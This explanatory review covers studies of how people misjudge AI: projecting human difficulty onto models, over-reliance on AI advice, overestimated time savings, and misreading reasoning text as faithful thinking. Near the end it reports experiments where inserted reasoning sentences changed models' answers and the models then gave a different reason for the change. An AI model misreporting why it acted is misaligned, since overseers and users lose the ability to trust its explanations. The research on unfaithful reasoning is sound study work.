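The experiments with ChatGPT covered a single subject, but an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), used questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to tracking the positions of football players. It collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

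For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom did not change how well they expected the model to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise. It did this fairly well, and its predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

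These generalisations matter because people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark, or standard test, fixes the questions in advance, but a user chooses them. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of a person's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A better model gives more correct answers, but it may also change which questions people ask.

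In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and all its answers are correct. The same user sees the second model solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it questions in all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided, a third of its answers are wrong, although it can do more than the first model.

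Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about each after seeing one answer. They scored how well those beliefs matched the model's answers, and varied how heavily misplaced confidence counted. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but the worst (0.379) for a user who needs to be 99% sure, as someone might with medical advice.

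The differences behind that reversal are small. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores depended almost entirely on how much people doubted wrong answers, and people were about equally poor at doubting every model's mistakes. The estimates also describe people's beliefs after seeing a single answer from an unnamed model, so they don't show how experienced GPT-4 users behaved. The result supports only the narrower claim that greater ability did not make a model's mistakes easier to foresee.

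People may not realise how badly they predict an AI. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a spaceship-landing game, then watched recordings of landings by people and by an AI and guessed how each would end. The researchers had made the two equally successful, but the AI had an unusual technique and tended to come down outside the landing area and slide along the ground into place. When students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the human successes and 66% of the human failures, compared with 62% of the AI's successes and 54% of its failures. Yet they thought they had done equally well with both, and the experiment gave them no feedback on their guesses that could have corrected this.

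### Whether newer models still fail in unexpected places

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not present its results as describing AI in general. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on 339 problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which they had error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved all but about two (99.4%). A user who saw only those answers would have almost no errors to misinterpret.

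Across the models in this study, difficulty for humans explained 27% of the variation in average accuracy between problems when models answered directly, and 18% when they reasoned first. The figure for GPT-3.5 on the TIMSS problems was 0.2%, but it isn't directly comparable because averaging over many models removes much of the luck in any one model's answers. *RIDE* (2025) found a similar overlap in competition mathematics, with a correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and models' average accuracy. Someone who assumes that a model is more likely to fail on harder mathematics will therefore be right more often than not, but still wrong fairly often.

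Models with similar scores can also fail on very different problems. Park and colleagues found that reasoning mainly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the problems people find hardest and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 with easier ones, although the two reached comparable accuracy. Reasoning sometimes did harm. Among 204 easier problems, there were 11 that one version of the open model Qwen3-VL solved without reasoning but got wrong with it, sometimes because it dropped a textbook method for something more elaborate.

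Mistakes on simple questions also persist outside exams. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (July 2025) tested models on famous puzzles, changed so that the answer was trivial. The models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. A person who can solve a hard puzzle can nearly always solve an easier version of it, so users who judge a model by human standards of difficulty will wrongly expect the same of the model.

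A year later, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as a missing prerequisite. The weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like those of the other models, so experience with one model's failures would be a poor guide to another's.

Some evidence points to similarities between people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 language models answered questions about cause and effect. Both made mistakes after small, seemingly irrelevant changes in wording, and they tended to struggle with the same items. But the strongest models, including GPT-5.2, were more accurate than people and resembled them less. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise concludes that as models improve, the problems that are hard for them differ more from those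 that are hard for people. It also reports that models reason at greater length about problems people find hard, even when the models are unlikely to get them wrong.

How well human difficulty predicts model difficulty also depends on the kind of work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that when models mark pupils' short answers, they do not reliably do badly on the questions where human markers disagree. Humans disagree when the marking scheme is vague, while models often have trouble with children's spelling. A school that tested an automatic marker mainly on the questions its teachers disagreed about could miss other questions that it marks badly.

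### Whether people have adjusted

If people have learned that AI is uneven, a mistake on an easy task should no longer surprise them much. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

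More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected a clear difference because two earlier studies had found that people judge a system more harshly for errors on easy tasks.

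People may have become used to AI that fails at simple things. After five failures, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the failures were on simple diagrams, while other participants did not. This gives the idea some support, but the analysis was exploratory, and the survey measured exposure to content about AI, not experience with AI tools.

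Other explanations are just as good. The tool's failures followed an obvious pattern, and participants saw a summary of them. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged. Bids may also be too insensitive a measure. A participant who had seen nine successes out of ten, expected the same again and didn't mind risk would have bid about 45 cents, far above the average of 27. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than failures on complex ones did. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors if the pattern is clear to them.

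Users of a general chatbot seldom get such a clear view, because they move between very different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what beliefs about an assistant people carry from one task to the next. In the experiment, 240 people used the same simulated assistant for ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning questions and ten questions about pictures, with the order of the three tasks varied. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% with pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every question and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right on the next one.

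Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over makes sense, because good work on one task can be evidence about another when the same system does both, though Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational choice. The carry-over misled participants here because the assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks.

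What happened next is a better sign of a problem. Within each task, the researchers compared every revision with the one Bayes' rule would recommend:

Δ*b* = (*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *m* is the estimate that Bayes' rule gives before the answer, *f* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *t* is the number of answers so far. *n*₀ is the weight of the participant's initial belief, measured in imagined past answers. The researchers calculated it by asking participants beforehand how they would revise their estimate after one right or one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70% with *n*₀ = 4 should drop by 0.7 / 5, or 14 points, if the first answer is wrong. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula gives. The changes were in the right direction, but a mistaken expectation from the previous task would take longer to fade than participants'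 own stated views implied.

No study has repeated the same test over several years, so it is unclear whether people project less than they did in 2023. Projection may also be a sensible way to start. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid projection's errors but might learn more slowly. Learning this way, a user who gives a chatbot twenty kinds of work would need perhaps dozens of checked answers for each, and much of that record could become useless when the company replaces the model.

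## Accepting wrong advice and overestimating time saved

Most people don't check enough answers to learn where a chatbot is reliable, but they still have to decide whether to accept each answer. Experiments can measure these decisions by recording what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice and what they chose afterwards. People also decide whether to use an AI at all, based partly on how much time they think it will save.

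### Measuring reliance

In the usual procedure, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only the questions on which the person and the AI first disagree, since people almost always keep an answer that the AI shares. They use three measures:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / all disagreements

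over-reliance = switches when the AI is wrong / disagreements when the AI is wrong

under-reliance = refusals to switch when the AI is right / disagreements when the AI is right

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 70 of them, and Ann and Ben are each right on 60 when they answer alone. Each disagrees with the AI on 40 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of those and wrong on the other 15.

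| | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Switch rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 15 of 25 | 6 of 15 | 52.5% | 40% | 40% | 69% |
| Ben | 20 of 25 | 1 of 15 | 52.5% | 20% | 7% | 79% |

Ann and Ben both switch 21 times, so the switch rate doesn't distinguish them. But Ben is much better at choosing when to switch, and does better than the AI alone. Ann would have got one more question right by copying the AI every time.

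Figures for over-reliance from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies don't all count the same cases. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used a definition that includes questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Ann's over-reliance is 70% by that definition, because it also counts 15 questions on which she had chosen the AI's wrong answer before she saw it. Another ten studies left such questions out, since someone who makes the same mistake independently hasn't relied on the AI.

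These measures also work only when there is a right answer, which open-ended writing often lacks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) instead measured how closely 47 people's texts resembled an AI's suggestion. Those who saw a complete suggestion wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. That shows influence but not necessarily over-reliance, because the suggestion may have been worth following.

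### Trust and reliance over thirty decisions

Raees and Papangelis point out that few studies examine how reliance develops over time. Srinivasan and Thomason followed it over sequences of 30 problems. Graduates answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a patient. On each problem, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

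Participants' trust after one problem predicted how they responded to the AI's advice on the next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The graduates also over-relied on the AI more when their trust was high and under-relied on it more when their trust was low.

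The simulated AI's successes were random, apart from their link to its stated confidence. Participants could learn something about its overall accuracy from a run of right answers, but the run didn't make the next answer any more likely to be right. Trust followed the AI's record only loosely. Its accuracy over the previous five problems correlated at 0.35 with reported trust, and the best of the five prediction methods the researchers tried reached 0.51. The results pool everyone's decisions, so they partly reflect differences between trusting and suspicious people, as well as changes in each person's trust during the session.

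### Explanations and sources

A wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, so an explanation may not help someone decide whether to accept an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them recognise right answers. Similarly, Welzel and Vincent summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones, but sources take time to read and a chatbot can invent them.

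Vasconcelos and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough to be worthwhile. If a chatbot adds up a restaurant bill and lists every item, a diner can spot a missing dessert in seconds. But a patient may need medical training to find a flaw in a chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis, so the explanation may only make the diagnosis more convincing.

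The effect of an explanation can also depend on when people see it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested explanations that appeared only when a participant's trust was low or high. The AI gave reasons for its answer if trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if trust was above 8.

| Explanation | Shown when trust is | Reliance error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | Below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | Rose by 10% to 19% |
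| Reasons against the answer | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover three versions of the experiment, and the gains apply only to disagreements at those levels of trust. Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Always showing reasons for the AI's answer lowered doctors' accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting graduates did worse if they were always shown reasons against its answer than if they were shown no explanation. The researchers suspect that people who saw every explanation saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

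The explanations also worked with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. But the method depends on measuring how much the user trusts the AI, and participants in the experiment reported their trust after every problem. An ordinary chatbot would have to interrupt its users to get these reports or estimate their trust without them. When participants saw reasons for the answer, they also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for some of the benefit.

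### Making people stop and decide

A delay can help even without an explanation. In the same study, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was "thinking" had little effect. Researchers call a step that interrupts quick acceptance a cognitive forcing function. According to Welzel and Vincent, Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance but often made the system harder to use and less satisfying.

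Another such step is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but they still often over-rely on it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). Their overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but copying the AI every time would have given them 78%.

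Everyone in that experiment made an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, so it can't show how much over-reliance this step prevented. Chen and colleagues then gave each person one of six further aids. Showing the AI's confidence level improved accuracy, while questions that prompted people to reflect did not. The paper is inconsistent about which explanations improved performance, naming written ones in the abstract and visual ones in the detailed results. With only 18 people per aid, small effects would have been hard to detect.

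The wider evidence reviewed by Raees and Papangelis is also mixed. Cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance, but several types of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided before they saw the advice, so that researchers could measure initial disagreement. Chatbot users often ask before they have formed an opinion, so these experiments may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. On the other hand, 20 of the studies used novices, who may have been less able to recognise a mistake than people working in their own field, and had less reason to look for one.

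### The time people expect AI to save

Someone who accepts only right answers from an AI still loses time if asking takes longer than doing the task alone. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with 2,691 people. The studies used 24 tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes each. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and the rest were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or naming five medallists.

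In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot running GPT-4o below the answer box. They used it on 47% of the tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer to use AI for only 33%. The gap was larger for easy tasks (38% against 20%). For example, 54% used the chatbot to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody in the other group had said they would.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how often they use AI. The chatbot's position on the page may also have encouraged people to use it. One participant in the third study explained, "I used AI because it was there." Some people had already worked out an answer and only wanted to check it. The researchers compared different people, so they couldn't tell whether any individual had misjudged their own behaviour.

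The second study compared expectations with measured times. About 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, and 1,001 did the tasks either alone or with the chatbot. Effort was the average of five ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
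| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their own working time well but expected tasks done with AI to take half as long as they actually did. Writing the request alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they expected the whole task to take with AI. They expected less from human help, predicting that a highly intelligent person would save them only about 11 seconds. When predicting effort, they correctly expected the tasks to be easy with AI but overestimated how hard they would be without it.

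The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from chance, and it combined gains on some tasks with losses on others. AI saved about 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 81 on editing a long passage, but naming one medallist took about 31 seconds longer with AI. Across the easy tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without it. A more capable model would not narrow this gap much, because typing the request takes most of the time.

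Some features of the study make AI look less useful than it may be. People in the AI group had to send at least one message even if they already knew the answer. Before comparing times, the researchers also removed wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% from those with AI. AI may therefore have reduced mistakes as well as effort, and someone who uses it for those reasons is not misjudging the time it saves.

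### Why using AI did not correct the belief

If people overestimate the time saved because they lack experience with AI, using it should make their estimates more accurate. The third study tested this with 592 people. The researchers assigned most of them to begin with two tasks, either with AI or alone, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

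People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Yu and colleagues then asked participants how much they agreed that working alone was faster. Both groups tended to agree, but those who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People who chose AI for the later tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who worked alone, so using AI had made participants' beliefs about speed slightly less accurate.

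Participants had little chance to discover this. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took, and nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Without a clock, a difference of seven or ten seconds is hard to notice when the tasks vary by more than that. The work may also feel quicker than it is. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that mental load and enjoyment affect people's sense of time, and the second study found that AI made the tasks less demanding.

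Getting a correct answer from the chatbot doesn't help users notice the lost time either. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people quickly learned to discount an overconfident AI because they saw after every answer whether it was right. But someone who asks a chatbot for another word for "enjoy" sees only that the word is fine, not that they could have thought of one faster themselves.

The third study can't show that this belief becomes entrenched, because the researchers measured everything within one session, immediately after two tasks. Some people may simply have kept using the method they started with. The researchers asked about speed after the final tasks, so it's also unclear whether early AI use changed people's belief directly or led them to use AI again and then defend that choice. People who started alone used AI about as often as the control group, which suggests that practice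 without AI did not reduce its use.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Software developers made a similar mistake over a much longer period. From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software projects. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

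Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed they had saved 20%. As with the short tasks, nobody did the same task with and without AI, so developers could only compare the time they remembered a task taking with AI to the time they imagined it would have taken without it.

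The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and METR's next experiment suggests that it did not last. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. AI reduced task time by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% among the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

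Becker and colleagues think these figures probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Timing became unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task largely by itself) was running.

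### Where the question stands at the end of 2026

AI tools have improved considerably since those experiments. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

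Evidence from AI companies also points to large gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. These figures measure a company's overall progress, so they can't show whether employees judge their own time savings correctly.

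Individual gains are still difficult to estimate. Kwa (2026), for example, argues that AI has more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold increase in the code that staff contribute each day, but others at METR disagree. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally more research, since coding is only part of the job.

People who use AI at work report even larger gains in speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that they typically believed AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Both estimates could be accurate, since someone might use AI to spend an hour building a data display that would otherwise have taken three days, but that they would never have considered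 worth three days' work.

METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the 2025 results, but they may also have adjusted too far or done different work. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

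Some users may be revising their estimates downwards. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have become more realistic, but the drop could also reflect a different group of respondents, new kinds of work, or more time spent correcting AI output.

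The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what current AI does for developers, but nobody knows whether they still overestimate the time it saves. When METR published its survey, the only study it knew of that had compared actual and perceived gains in the same people was its own from 2025. Repeating that comparison has become harder because it requires developers to work without AI, which many no longer want to do. They are less likely to do so the more convinced they are that AI saves time.

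## Reading reasoning text as a record of how the model reached its answer

Reasoning models write step-by-step text before they answer. This text influences the answer, but it can leave out what decided the answer, and readers are poor at judging how the text influenced it. It is natural to read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer because it often includes false starts, corrections and remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". An accurate record would be more useful than a confidence figure because the user could look for the step that went wrong.

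Researchers call reasoning text faithful to the degree that it reflects the process behind the answer. DeepSeek R1, an open model, shows its reasoning text in full. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against treating reasoning text as thinking, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of it.

### Why the text looks like thinking

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a reasoning model to someone working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, perhaps in their own abbreviations. An onlooker would not see the calculations the person did in their head, and might misunderstand the abbreviations.

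A language model adds one token at a time, and only the sequence of tokens carries information from one step to the next. The sequence therefore has to contain what the model needs to continue, but it doesn't have to contain everything the model computed.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program writing the sequence needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but someone who sees only the list can't tell which calculation the program did. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 at the end. This list would be just as useful to the program but would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. The example shows that text can help a model even if it is incomplete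 or doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true of the text real models write.

People read the text as thinking anyway, for several reasons. Models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of worked reasoning, and the text is usually called a "chain of thought". DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's text, when the model seemed to realise something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" because something has changed in their mind, whereas writing "aha" only gives the model one more token to read. R1's training also rewarded correct final answers without checking whether the text before them was sound.

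### Eighty readers and fifty questions

Levy and colleagues cite an experiment of their own that tested whether readers can tell how one sentence of reasoning text depends on another. R1 and another open model, Qwen3-32B, had solved word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics. The researchers prepared each question as follows:

1. They split the reasoning text into sentences and chose one as the target.
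2. They deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always picked its most probable next token, so any change came from the deletion.
3. Another model rated the new sentence from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the original in meaning and in its role in the solution.
4. They repeated this for the other earlier sentences, then offered participants four of them. Deleting one of the four had changed the target substantially, and deleting any of the other three had not.

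Participants saw the problem, the text up to the target, and the start of the sentence that the model wrote when the crucial one was missing. They had to pick the crucial sentence.

In one question, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that. R1 calculated that a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this doubt depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price of $3, but R1 still expressed doubt without that sentence. The doubt depended instead on the first sentence of the text, "Okay, let's see." Without it, R1 went straight on to "Therefore, the total cost should be". Perhaps the casual opening made R1 more likely to interrupt itself later. A reader who takes the text as a person's working would naturally look for the reason for the doubt in the arithmetic.

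The 80 participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or engineering, people with a master's degree and frequent users of AI did no better than others. The 68 who had seen reasoning text before averaged 29%, and the 12 who had not averaged 30%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help. Their scores were also unrelated to how well they expected to do.

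### A shared reading that was usually wrong

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence from the four options, which would almost never happen if they were guessing at random. But that sentence was the right answer on only ten of the 25 questions (40%, though the abstract gives 42%). With so few questions, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 23% to 59%.

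Participants probably agreed because they all read the text as they would read a person's working, and looked for the sentence that would give a person a reason to write the next one. They worked separately, and their agreement did not depend on each expecting the others to choose the same sentence. In Lewis's terms, it was a shared habit and not a convention.

Agreement of this kind makes the misreading harder to notice. A user who is unsure what a passage of reasoning text shows might ask a colleague, who would often give the same wrong interpretation. Agreement between people who have judged separately is normally evidence that they are right, but it is much weaker evidence when they share a mistaken assumption.

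### How much the test can show

Deleting one sentence at a time is an imperfect measure of dependence, because the text may contain the same information twice. In another question, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplied 4 by 20. Most participants chose an early sentence that gave the ratio between the two cities. Deleting that sentence made little difference, but Qwen could still read the ratio immediately before the target, where the text repeated it. These participants had correctly identified a fact that the calculation needed, but their choice was scored as wrong. To detect this dependence, the researchers would have had to delete both copies.

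The measure can also count a small change as a large one. In a problem about dance classes, R1 wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without the crucial sentence, it began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". Both calculate a quarter of 16. The test therefore measures what influenced the next sentence, and that may not have influenced the final answer.

A low score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. People might be equally bad at predicting how a classmate's notes would change without a particular line. The experiment included no text written by people, so it can't show that the difficulty is specific to AI.

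Scores averaged 38% for R1's text and 21% for Qwen's. The average for Qwen's text is lower than guessing would give, so something in those questions drew people towards wrong options. It may have been the way Qwen writes, but each model had only about 25 questions, and the questions offered different sentences to choose from. More repetition in Qwen's text, as in the sheep problem, could also produce this result.

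The researchers chose simple arithmetic so participants could concentrate on how the sentences were connected. On harder problems, the model may depend more on what it has written, which could make the connections easier or harder to follow. The experiment used raw text from two open models, while most users of the main commercial chatbots see summaries. The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that people who can follow a text as an argument still can't reliably tell which of its sentences influenced the next.

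### Changing the text changes the answer

Reasoning text may still affect a model's answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning text of R1 and two Qwen models as if the models had written them. The models were answering requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Normally, more than 99% of their lists included the expected item, in this case Einstein.

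The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out. With a hostile reason (hatred of humans), the item remained in 26% of R1's lists and about 8% of each Qwen model's. With a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, it remained in 44% of R1's lists and 7% and 14% of the two Qwen models' lists. When asked afterwards why the item was missing, the models often gave a reason other than the inserted one.

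This shows that reasoning text can determine an answer. But the inserted sentences were explicit instructions about what to leave out, so the result doesn't show that every ordinary sentence has this effect.

### Text that helps without being a valid derivation

Reasoning text could also help a model even if the steps don't justify the answer. This is hard to test in ordinary language, because a program can't easily check whether each step follows. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial word problems. In one, the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains from the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. The problem generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every line.

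The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. When they trained a model only on valid text, 0.5% of its correct answers to 15-operation problems came without a valid derivation, compared with 31.6% for 23-operation problems.

The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value, so some of the invalid derivations may be nearly correct. Almost half of the invalid derivations had errors of form that a reader could find without looking at the problem. The rest passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, so a user who skims for calculation mistakes would miss them.

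The researchers also trained models on damaged text. In some versions they scrambled the words in the first part, and in another they replaced the whole text with one from a different problem.

| Text used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
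| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 17.7% |

No model trained on damaged text produced a valid derivation, but the model trained with 30% scrambling did far better at 15 operations than the one trained with no text, so partly unreadable text can still be useful to a model. The content matters too, since accuracy fell as scrambling increased, and training on text from another problem was no better than training on no text. Kambhampati and colleagues report a different result for mazes, where swapping the text between problems maintained or improved accuracy.

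Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to leading models, which are far larger and train on ordinary language. But their experiment shows that a model can give a correct answer with an unsound derivation, even when every training example was sound, and that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a sound derivation as problems become less familiar.

### Text that continues after the answer is fixed

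Readers may also assume that the model is still deciding as long as the text is still deliberating. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for possible next tokens. They counted the model as committed at a step if the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3, and then measured how often this matched the text:

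agreement = (1/*T*) × Σₜ 1[*cₜ* = *aₜ*]

Here *T* is the number of steps, *cₜ* is 1 if the model is committed at step *t*, *aₜ* is 1 if the answer has appeared in the text by then, and the bracketed term is 1 when *cₜ* and *aₜ* match. If a model commits at step 3 of a ten-step text but the answer appears only at step 10, *cₜ* and *aₜ* match at steps 1, 2 and 10, so agreement is 30%.

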